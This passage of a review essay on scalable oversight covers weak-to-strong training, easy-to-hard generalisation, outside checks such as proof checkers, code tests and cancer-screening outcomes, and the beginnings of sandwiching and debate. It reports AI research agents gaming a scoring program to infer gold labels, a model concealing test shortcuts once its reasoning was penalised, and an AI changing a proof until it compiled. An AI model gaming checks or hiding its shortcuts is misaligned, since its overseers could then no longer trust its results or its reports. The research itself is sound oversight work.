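| Reward modelling (predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer) | About 10%; almost never above 20% |

The student models beat their supervisors in almost every test, which is surprising because training rewarded them only for matching the supervisors' labels. But the worst results were on reward modelling, the task closest to how developers train assistants. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

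On chess, larger students recovered less of the gap, and some students of very weak supervisors did worse than the same models without fine-tuning. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (July 2026) explains that this can happen because imitating a weaker model holds a strong student back and damages abilities it already has. The paper's method instead trains the student on the difference between a stronger and a weaker model. Burns's group improved the chess results by having each model in a series label puzzles for a slightly larger one, but this approach helped little on language questions and not at all on reward modelling.

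Students also learned their supervisors' mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping training when accuracy against gold labels peaked would have added about 15 points of performance gap recovered (PGR) on language questions and 5 on reward modelling.

The research group EleutherAI replicated the basic effect on 21 language datasets, with a small Qwen model as supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as student. Most of the modifications it tried did not help, and only one, a version of the confidence loss introduced by Burns's group, showed signs of a consistent benefit.

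### Letting the student disagree

The confidence loss trains the student partly on the supervisor's labels and partly on its own current answers. For a yes-or-no question, the student's target is

$$(1-\alpha)\,f_w+\alpha\,\hat f,$$

where $f_w$ is the probability of "yes" according to the supervisor, and $\hat f$ is the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students.

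Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 70% and the student gives it 20%. Rounding turns the student's answer into 0, so the target is $0.25\times0.7+0.75\times0=0.175$. Plain training would have pulled the student up to 70%, but this target makes it slightly more confident in "no". That helps the student resist the supervisor's mistake if "no" is right, but strengthens the student's own mistake if "yes" is right.

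With $\alpha$ at 0.75, even a "yes" label given with full certainty can raise this target only to 0.25, so the student's answer can change only through labels on other questions. This is a form of sharpening, and it helps when the student is right more often than the supervisor on questions where they disagree.

On the language questions, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. With smaller students, which had less knowledge of their own to draw on, it did slightly worse than plain training.

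The method also depends on knowing what proportion of answers should be "yes". Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes", which suited their balanced datasets. A developer looking for rare faults would have to estimate that proportion, perhaps from the supervisor's unreliable labels.

Other researchers have tried to work out which labels to trust. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses first checking whether the strong model already knows the answer. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of gold labels to train a network that predicts when the supervisor is right. It keeps only the labels the network trusts, then uses each trained student as the next supervisor. However, the network takes the supervisor's internal activations as input, which a human supervisor doesn't have. Developers would need to predict human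 errors from something else, such as the question or the time a grader spent on it.

### When a student can outgrow its supervisor

A student's accuracy depends on the kind of mistakes its supervisor makes as well as their number. Burns's group compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different errors. When the errors were random, the student could not predict them and became much more accurate than its labels. When the supervisor was a simpler classifier built from some of the student's own features, the student could reproduce its errors and barely improved on it.

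This resembles the role of error coherence in majority voting, and theoretical results are consistent with it. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) reviews one line of work that proves weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when the student cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes, and another that finds the gain grows with the disagreement between the two models. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) adds that the supervisor must generalise well and have reasonable confidence levels, and that too much training makes the student overfit to the supervisor's labels.

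Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, derive a limit for a simplified network. Let $w$ be the student's parameters and $v_*$ the correct ones. The constant $\mu$ measures how strongly the true task pulls the student towards $v_*$, and $\phi$ is an upper limit on how much the supervisor's bias distorts the training gradient. If the student starts close enough to the truth, then

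$$\langle\nabla L(w),\,w-v_*\rangle\ \ge\ \mu\|w-v_*\|^2-\phi\|w-v_*\|.$$

The left side is positive when the average training step points towards the truth. The right side is positive only while the distance $\|w-v_*\|$ is greater than $\phi/\mu$, so further improvement is guaranteed only beyond that distance. More labels from the same biased supervisor do not extend the guarantee to smaller distances.

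The guarantee applies only if pretraining has brought the student close enough. Yao and colleagues tested this on hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at different points in pretraining. Only the later versions beat their supervisors. The change was fairly abrupt and tended to come as the models began to represent concepts as simple directions in their activations.

The student's prior knowledge may not fully explain how it outperforms its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that a student with 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor with 70% because the two models have different knowledge. On this account, the supervisor teaches the student something new as well as bringing out what it already knew. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that a student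 can outperform its supervisor without being larger, in a simple case where both fit the same kind of linear model and training is not stopped early. These explanations are less useful when the supervisor has almost no knowledge that the student lacks.

### Methods found by AI agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested four existing methods, using a Qwen base model with 4 billion parameters as the student and a Qwen chat model with half a billion as the supervisor. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning the methods to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred, and their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 23%.

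They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments, shared their findings, and reached a PGR of 97% within five more days. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000.

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 93%, combined weak labels with Contrast-Consistent Search. This unsupervised probe sorts statements into two groups but does not determine which group is true. Weak labels can settle this if they are right more often than wrong, so the method picks whichever labelling matches most of them. It then gives more weight to training examples on which the probe and the supervisor agree.

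The 97% figure reflects this dataset more than it reflects how well supervision works without an expert. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a scoring program that held the gold labels. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best, and some changed single predictions and inferred the labels from the change in score. A developer whose model exceeded every expert would have no such program. On programming questions, agents ran the code instead of relying on either model.

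The methods' results on other tasks give a better idea of what the agents had found. The best method also worked on separate maths and coding data. Another worked on maths but failed on coding, because it relied on the student's unaided judgement, which was much weaker there. When the researchers adapted a third method to Claude Sonnet 4 and their production training system, it improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues think they may not have drawn out the base model's preferences well enough. That is plausible, but the method was meant to solve the problem of drawing out a model's knowledge.

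### Training on easy questions

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) reported encouraging early results for easy-to-hard generalisation, mainly on a Llama 2 base model with 70 billion parameters.

The researchers measured difficulty in seven ways, because there is no single standard. Six were human measures: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh was how difficult a question was for smaller models. On school science questions, for example, grades 3 to 5 counted as easy and grade 8 as hard. On GSM8K maths problems, two or three steps counted as easy and six to eleven as hard. The measures agreed poorly with one another, although the model's accuracy fell as each rose.

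The supervision gap recovered compares three scores on the hard questions:

$$\frac{\text{trained on easy}-\text{untrained}}{\text{trained on hard}-\text{untrained}}.$$

If an untrained model scored 40%, one trained on easy questions 58% and one trained on hard questions 60%, the result would be 90%. Hase and colleagues chose this measure because, unlike PGR, it does not count what the strong model could already do.

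Easy questions usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, often with only ten examples in the prompt. With 10% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones mislabeled, training on the easy ones gave higher accuracy on hard questions than training on the hard ones. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, the share of the gap recovered fell from 74% with eighth-grade training questions to 57% with third-grade ones.

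Training on easy questions with correct labels also removes the need for early stopping, provided there are suitable safeguards against overfitting. In the lecture slides *Scalable Reward Learning*, Hase draws on theoretical work by Medvedev and colleagues to point out that early stopping is very important when the supervisor makes mistakes.

The main challenge to the 2024 results comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They took difficulty from the records of more than 4,000 models on each of six datasets, using a formula from educational testing:

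$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is a model's ability and $\beta$ is a question's difficulty. Fitting the formula to the records estimates both. Kordi and colleagues sorted each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, trained seven Qwen and Llama models on one group at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

Training helped most on questions about as hard as the training questions. As the difference in difficulty grew, the benefit shrank, and some models ended up less accurate than before training. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, training on the easiest group helped with other easy questions, but performance got worse on questions of about middle difficulty and above. On GSM8K, Qwen models improved moderately across difficulty levels, while Llama models mostly did not.

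Human measures of difficulty poorly matched difficulty for the models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the best match was 0.56, for answer length on one maths dataset. On MMLU-Pro, answer length scored −0.28. Kordi and colleagues therefore suspect that the earlier "hard" questions included many that are easy for models.

That objection is weaker for supervising a model that exceeds experts. Developers run out of labels on questions that are hard for people, and it helps if the model finds some of those questions easy. Kordi's results give reason for caution about questions that are also hard for the model.

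The two groups also measured different things. Hase's group measured how much of the benefit of training on hard data a model could get from easy data, while Kordi's measured whether training improved the model at all. Kordi's models had already learned to follow instructions, so they probably had less to gain from a few examples. Burns and colleagues' chess results fit this explanation. Their models had seen many games in pretraining, and fine-tuning them on puzzles rated easy based on human play left them no better, or slightly worse, on the hardest puzzles.

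Labels on easy questions seem most useful for showing a base model what people want from it. Hase and colleagues argue that their models learned more than the format of the task, because very simple examples in the right format did not have the same effect. But in tests of unsupervised elicitation by Shrivastava's group, even randomly labelled examples closed much of the performance gap, so some of the improvement may still come from learning the format.

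### Harder questions, or different ones?

Even the hardest questions in these experiments had known answers. A college physics problem may be a longer version of a school one, but deciding whether an untested drug will work requires weighing incomplete evidence, and the answer may depend on an experiment nobody has run. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

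A change in the kind of data can do more damage than an increase in difficulty. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that plain weak-to-strong training failed when the kind of data changed, and that students often ended up worse than their supervisors. It proposes using several supervisors and learning during training how much weight to give each one. This method outperformed others by over 30% on the shifted tasks and gave more weight to the more accurate supervisors. It can't help much if all the supervisors share a mistake, as experts in one field may. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) considers biases that affect both the supervisor and the data. It proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, which again relies on confidence being a sign of accuracy.

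Pretraining may also have made the experiments too easy. The pretraining data probably included expert discussions of school science, so a model may only need to recall what experts wrote to give the right answer. Burns's group call this pretraining leakage, and Hase's group could not rule out that their models had seen the actual test questions. Knowledge that no person has written down could be harder to elicit.

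The image experiment is the best evidence against this objection. The student model had learned from photographs without any labels, and it still recovered 42% of the gap. This shows that weak labels can bring out knowledge that a model acquired without human answers. However, people can easily recognise objects in photographs, and people had chosen the categories.

### The truth or the supervisor's opinion

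A model trained by either method could end up as a direct translator, which answers with what is true, or a human simulator, which answers with what its supervisor would say. The supervisor is right on every easy question, so labels on easy questions fit both rules, however many there are.

Error-prone labels on hard questions favour the wrong rule, which is to imitate the supervisor rather than tell the truth. Suppose a model knows all the right answers and can also predict everything its supervisor will say. The supervisor is right 90% of the time, and the model initially treats the mistakes as random. For ten labels with one mistake, the truth rule gives the labels a probability of $0.9^9\times0.1\approx0.039$ and the imitation rule gives them a probability of 1, which favours imitation by a factor of about 26. For a hundred labels with ten mistakes, the factor is about $10^{14}$.

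Neural networks do not learn this neatly, but the calculation suggests why a model that tends to answer truthfully might keep that tendency through a short training run and lose it in a long one, as many of the students did on reward modelling.

The danger depends on how well the model can predict its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues used a small language model as the supervisor and found, to their surprise, that larger student models copied its mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though training rewarded copying. This is the most hopeful result for the approach, but its relevance to human supervisors is doubtful because pretraining gives a language model far more practice at predicting people's errors than a small model's.

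Burns's group tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question ("I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect"), so that copying the supervisor took no skill. Average PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss, although a few tasks still showed a real gain. A model supervised by people would have to infer their opinions instead of reading them, so its case would fall somewhere between this test and the original one.

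Many human mistakes follow simple patterns, such as favouring longer answers. When Burns and colleagues made labels wrong on the longest questions, keeping the overall error rate the same, student models learned these errors much faster than they learned a small model's natural mistakes.

Burns and colleagues defend the approach by arguing that the supervisor does not have to teach a strong model anything new. For example, a model that can write complicated code should already have some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. Hase's group suggests that training on easy questions may lead a model to rely on an internal representation of truthfulness, which should not depend on how hard the question is. Neither argument shows that truth would be more salient to the model than human opinion, which it must also represent. Canavan and colleagues found that probes trained on easy labels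 could still follow the wrong concept.

There is some evidence that training a model to imitate weak labels does not destroy its underlying knowledge. On a selection of language tasks, a linear probe trained on gold labels reached 72% accuracy on the original model and 78% on a model first fine-tuned on weak labels, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on gold labels. Fine-tuning on weak labels therefore made the correct answers easier to extract from the model's activations, even though the model's own answers were less accurate than the probe's. However, training the probe still required gold labels.

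Burns and colleagues hope to use weak-to-strong training on models only moderately better than people, and then have those models help with research on stronger ones. Their plan assumes that base models do not pursue long-term goals of their own or deceive their trainers, and that a concept such as honesty comes naturally enough to a model for people to bring it out. They say that these assumptions need testing, and they do not present the method as a finished solution.

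Adding checkable questions that people usually get wrong would help only up to a point. Suppose a careful team spends a week on each of 200 such questions. A model could not match the team's labels by giving the answers a hurried grader would give, but it could match them equally well by giving the true answers or by giving the answers a careful team would reach after a week. On questions that the careful team would also get wrong, the model could still follow either of these two rules.

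## Where can checks outside the model replace the expert?

A model trained on a careful team's labels may learn to predict what the team would say instead of what is true. A proof checker removes that risk because its verdict does not depend on anyone's beliefs. The case for doing without expert judgement is strongest where a program or a later event settles whether an answer is right, because developers can then train and test a model on questions that no expert could answer. However, training also rewards the model for exploiting whatever the check leaves out.

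### How strict a check has to be

The harder the question, the fewer wrong answers a check can afford to let through. Suppose a model is right with probability $p$, and a check accepts a share $a$ of its right answers and a share $b$ of its wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}.$$

The table assumes that the check accepts every right answer.

| Wrong answers that the check accepts | Accepted answers that are right, if the model is right half the time | Accepted answers that are right, if the model is right once in 1,000 attempts |
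|---|---|---|
| 30% | 77% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 99% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 99.99% | 91% |

The top row roughly matches how often the human graders in Wen and Zhong's programming experiment accepted wrong programs, even before the model was trained on approval. Such graders can still give a useful signal on questions the model often gets right. On a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts, nearly everything they accept would be wrong. A check that accepts one in ten thousand wrong answers still works there, which is why proof checkers matter so much for questions beyond human experts.

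### When the model is its own checker

He et al. showed that training a model on its own confidence, or on agreement among its own answers, eventually fails, and they expect outside checks to do better. They argue that a compiler stays equally reliable as the model improves, whereas a reward based on the model's confidence changes with the model. They compared the two approaches on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 9 and a target of 30, one solution is 4 × 9 − 6. A solution is much easier to check than to find.

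Two Qwen base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were trained on 4,000 puzzles and tested on 1,000 others. One reward was the average log-probability the model gave its own solution. A second came from a program that checked whether the expression was correct. For the third, self-verification, the model was given its own answer and a new prompt to confirm that the expression used each number exactly once and equalled the target, and then to return True or False.

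Both models became more accurate with self-verification than with the confidence reward. Around step 200 of the run, the share of correct verdicts fell, which He and colleagues attribute to the model exploiting its own checker. The share then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the number of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising.

The result depended on how well the model followed instructions. The smaller base model learned with only one of two verification prompts. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from above 60% to above 80%.

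This is good evidence that asking a model to check an answer can produce a better reward than asking how confident it is. It is weaker evidence for outside checks, although He and colleagues present it as a case study of them, because the checker was the same model under a different prompt. In Countdown, a short program can also check an expression perfectly, so the model's verdict isn't needed. Developers would want self-verification for questions that no program can check, and the model's verdicts are likely to be worse on those.

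He and colleagues also count unlabelled text as an outside source of rewards. A model can reason about a document and earn a reward for predicting what comes next, and the supply of text is practically unlimited. But a model trained this way also learns any mistakes that the documents share.

### Proofs

Writing a proof in enough detail for a proof checker to test every step used to take a huge amount of work. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and ran to 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which AI had generated 13 million lines in 11 days.

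Checking a proof that long can require a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that an ordinary computer ran out of memory on the Fermat proof. The proof did compile on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

These drawbacks are small compared with what AI has done with the method. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) tracks the 100 open problems that mathematical papers mention most often, and finds that 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than in 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a year was four. Only a fifth of the AI results on the 300 most-mentioned problems were counterexamples, which are often easy to check, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

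Some AI proofs don't come in a form that a computer can check. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result and reports that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three papers and repaired 14. According to Xena, the three withdrawn papers shared a sign error and had no Lean code.

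A proof checker doesn't check whether a formal statement matches what people meant. Xena gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem says that $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and the attempt doesn't exclude it. The equation holds when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all zero, so the formal statement is false.

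A mistake in writing down a theorem is dangerous when it makes the statement too easy to prove. If somebody left out the hard cases, a model could prove what remained and collect its full reward. A mistake that makes the statement false is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement.

How much this matters depends on the length of the statement. One of OpenAI's results rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in part of the region where they might lie. Its formal statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. However, an AI company, Axiom, has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Xena knows of nobody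 who claims to have checked those definitions carefully, and says that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

That is reasonable evidence, since a wrong definition would probably make such a precise theorem false. But the argument relies on how well the definition and theorem fit together, and a proof checker was supposed to make that kind of argument unnecessary.

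For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

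The written proof may also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, point out that an AI translating a proof into Lean can change the argument until it compiles. They show that this happened with OpenAI's result that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up, so the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. This matters to readers who want to learn from the written argument, because Lean has checked a different one, but not to those who only want to know whether the formal theorem is true.

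DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole enterprise. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read it, criticise it and use it. They now argue that hundreds of unreadable proofs only use up the attention this process needs. Like the Association for Human Mathematics, they worry about whether people understand the mathematics. Human understanding matters much less in training, where the aim is to reward correct reasoning and nobody has to read the results.

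Misstated theorems also do less harm in training than in publication. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, trained on millions of problems that AI had translated into formal language, surely with many mistakes. A proof of a misstated theorem is still a correct proof of the statement as written, so the model can learn from it unless the mistake has made the problem trivial.

### Programs and games

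Running a program takes little time and shows what it does on a particular input. Some systems use this to train a model without human-written problems or solutions. The model writes its own programming exercises, and running the code provides the reference answers. For most software, however, the developer wants a program that works on every input, and a test suite contains only some of them. A model asked for a program that sorts any list could pass five tests by writing one that just stores the five sorted lists.

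A proof would cover every input, but somebody would have to write a formal statement of what the program should do. That statement takes a few lines for a sorting program, but for a hospital's booking system it would take a lot of expert work, with the same risk of leaving something out.

Developers can penalise models for gaming the tests, but that can go wrong too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not mean that it was taking fewer. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

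A developer who knows that a test suite has gaps will want another way to catch cheating, and reading the model's reasoning is an obvious one. But once that reasoning affects the reward, it becomes another check for the model to get around. Google also reports that Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading in rare cases during training.

The rules of games leave almost no gaps of this kind. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules and the results of millions of games against itself, without studying human games or having experts judge its moves. It then beat an earlier version, which had defeated a human champion, by 100 games to none.

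The result of a game does not show which moves were good, so a program that learns from results needs an enormous number of games to work that out. Results also do not show how the program would do against kinds of opponents it has never played. In 2023, an amateur repeatedly beat a Go program that was far stronger than any human professional, using a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to exploit it. Every training game had been scored correctly under the rules, but self-play had not produced the positions in which the program was weak.

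### Attacks that can be run

Cryptography offers an unusually good check because the tester chooses the answer in advance and does not need to understand how the attack works. The tester picks a secret key, runs the attack using only what a real attacker would see, and sees whether it recovers the key.

In July 2026, a check outside the model confirmed a weakness that expert reviewers had missed in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK that makes its keys much easier to recover. The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The researcher who supervised it had a background in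 theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management.

For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the attack cut the expected number of operations needed to recover a key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys are still impractical to attack, so the claim that they are also weaker than advertised relies on mathematics. Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. According to The Hacker News (2026), the designers confirmed the weakness and then withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after publication.

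In the same project, Claude also found a way to speed up the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened version has seven rounds of scrambling instead of ten. The faster attack still can't be run, because it requires the encryption of $2^{105}$ chosen messages, more than anyone could ever collect, so the only way to check it is to follow the argument. Claude took a week to find it, and two researchers, who were not cryptographers, took nearly a month to become confident that it was right.

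Anthropic says its researchers have spent the vast majority of their time on this work checking Claude's results. In cryptography, then, the outside check has replaced the expert for attacks that can be run, but the main limit is now a shortage of people who can check the rest.

Testing attacks can prove that a scheme is weak but not that it is strong, however many attacks fail. HAWK's two years of review were a long series of failed attacks. A developer could therefore use this check to train a model to break ciphers, but not to design ciphers that nobody will ever break.

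A working attack also doesn't show how much a flaw matters. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that for cURL and OpenSSL, two programs that much of the internet relies on, most of the extra vulnerability reports in 2026 credited AI. Yet databases of flaws that attackers have used grew much more slowly than databases of known flaws, and the most severe categories tended to grow less than the others. Developers may have fixed many of the flaws before anyone could use them. A model looking for anything it can break also seems likely to find many flaws that few attackers would bother with.

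### Waiting for the outcome

In medicine, what later happens to the patient often shows whether a diagnosis was right. A radiologist who reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, may miss a cancer that a doctor diagnoses a year later. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are called interval cancers. They count against whoever read the mammogram, with or without AI, regardless of what any radiologist thought at the time.

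*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) used interval cancers to test AI in Sweden. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and helped them spot possible cancers.

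| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18. This is consistent with anything from about a third fewer of these cancers to almost a fifth more. The result met the trial's goal of showing that AI was at most 20% worse. The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant.

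The same figures imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and about 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 260 without. So screening with AI found roughly 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up later. Chance could explain some of this gap. Many of the extra cancers may also have been growing too slowly to cause symptoms before the next screening. Finding those early might save lives or lead to treatment the women never needed, and a count of interval cancers cannot show which.

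The trial is excellent evidence about a finished system, but outcomes like these would be a poor source of training rewards because they are rare and slow to arrive. Only about 175 interval cancers occurred among nearly 106,000 women. The last women joined in December 2022, and the results appeared in January 2026. A developer who waited that long for each round of training would be working on an obsolete model.

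Expert doctors also still had to establish the outcome by diagnosing the later cancers, though they had better evidence than a radiologist has at screening. Time and further examination replaced the radiologist's judgement, and this works only for conditions that eventually become apparent.

### Questions with no outcome to wait for

Much expert work never gets this kind of check. If a patient has an operation and recovers, nobody finds out whether they would have recovered without it. A randomised trial can answer that question for a large group of patients, but not for an individual. A historian's explanation of why a war began will never be decisively tested, and a plan for making a dangerous technology safe may not get a real test until it is too late to change the plan.

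Yang and colleagues add tasks where several answers are good and their quality depends on context, preferences or long-term consequences, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. Another model can grade these answers, but it has the same weaknesses as any reward model.

People disagree about how far this limits AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, training on outside checks mostly improves models at tasks that have such checks, and the expert remains necessary for the rest.

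Evidence from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, partly conflicts with this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) estimates the longest tasks that models can complete at least half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. On METR's largely software tasks, this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

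Both accounts could be true, since models can improve at both kinds of task while the gap between them grows. Suppose the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months where answers are checkable and every, say, 7.2 months where they are not. After a year, models would handle tasks about ten times as long in the first case and three times as long in the second. Progress on open-ended work would look fast on its own, even though the gap had more than tripled.

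METR's finding is evidence against the strongest version of the pessimistic view, that models learn nothing useful for open-ended work from tasks with clear answers. But it does not disprove that view, because developers also train models on human preferences and on grades from other models, and either could have caused the improvement.

The evidence is also likely to be weakest where it matters most, which is when models exceed human experts on tasks without an outside check. Measuring progress on such a task requires people who can recognise good work, and their scores can track that progress while models are worse than they are. If a model became better than its judges at designing experiments, for example, the judges might mark down a design because they did not see its point, and the scores could level off even though the model was still improving.

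## Can non-experts judge a stronger model with the help of other models?

When neither a program nor a later event can show whether an answer is right, developers can have a human judge it with help from other models. The judge then doesn't need to know enough to answer the question, but does need to be able to tell which of the models' claims are true.

### Sandwiching

To test whether such help works, researchers need questions that the judge cannot answer but somebody else can. In 2021, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get the model to do a task well, without help from experts or anything experts have written. Experts then assess the result, and if it isn't good enough, the non-experts try another method. The goal is to find a method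 that works on the first attempt, without experts to check the result.

Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with outdated studies and uninformed posts. The non-experts would have to get the model to give only sound advice, and they could not consult a doctor or a textbook.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* describes a simplified version from 2022 that used gold labels in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions from school to professional level. Others came from the QuALITY reading test, with a five-minute limit that was too short for participants to read the whole story.

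| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts or untimed readers | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model alone on both tests. But the experiment was small, with five participants per test, and the researchers dropped one from each group because that person scored higher without the model than the model did. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer would, although their accuracy barely improved as they went along.

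Access to the model also made people overconfident. On MMLU, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%. When the weighted vote had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little to challenge them.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and suggested that much of the MMLU gain may have come from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest. Participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they were most accurate when they sent none. Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't prove that the conversations were useless.

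A rough calculation shows how much that strategy could achieve. Suppose people know the answers to 43% of the questions and guess among four options on the others. Alone, they would score about 57%, as they did. With a plain prompt, the model was also right 57% of the time. If people used its answer wherever they would otherwise have guessed, and it was equally accurate on those questions, they would score

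$$0.43+0.57\times0.57\approx 75\%,$$

which is what people with the model scored. In reality, the model was probably less accurate on questions that people found hard, so some of the gain may have come from real checking.

Accepting the model's answer whenever the judge can't answer a question stops working as a strategy as models improve. If a model is right on 95% of questions, and all its mistakes are on questions the judge can't answer, the judge will also score 95% and correct none of them.

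The reading test is better evidence that people can oversee a model. Recchia and colleagues found no link in this test between the length of a conversation and its success, and participants could not have known the answers beforehand. Many asked the model for a quotation and then searched for it in the story. People can do this without having read the story, but they need a trustworthy text to search.

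### How debate works

In an ordinary conversation with a model, nobody objects when the model is persuasive and wrong. Debate adds an opponent. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018, when all three worked at OpenAI. In its simplest form it has four steps:

1. Two copies of a model take opposite sides on a question.
2. They take turns to argue, and each tries to expose mistakes in the other's case.
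3. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks a winner.
4. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser, so both get better at winning.

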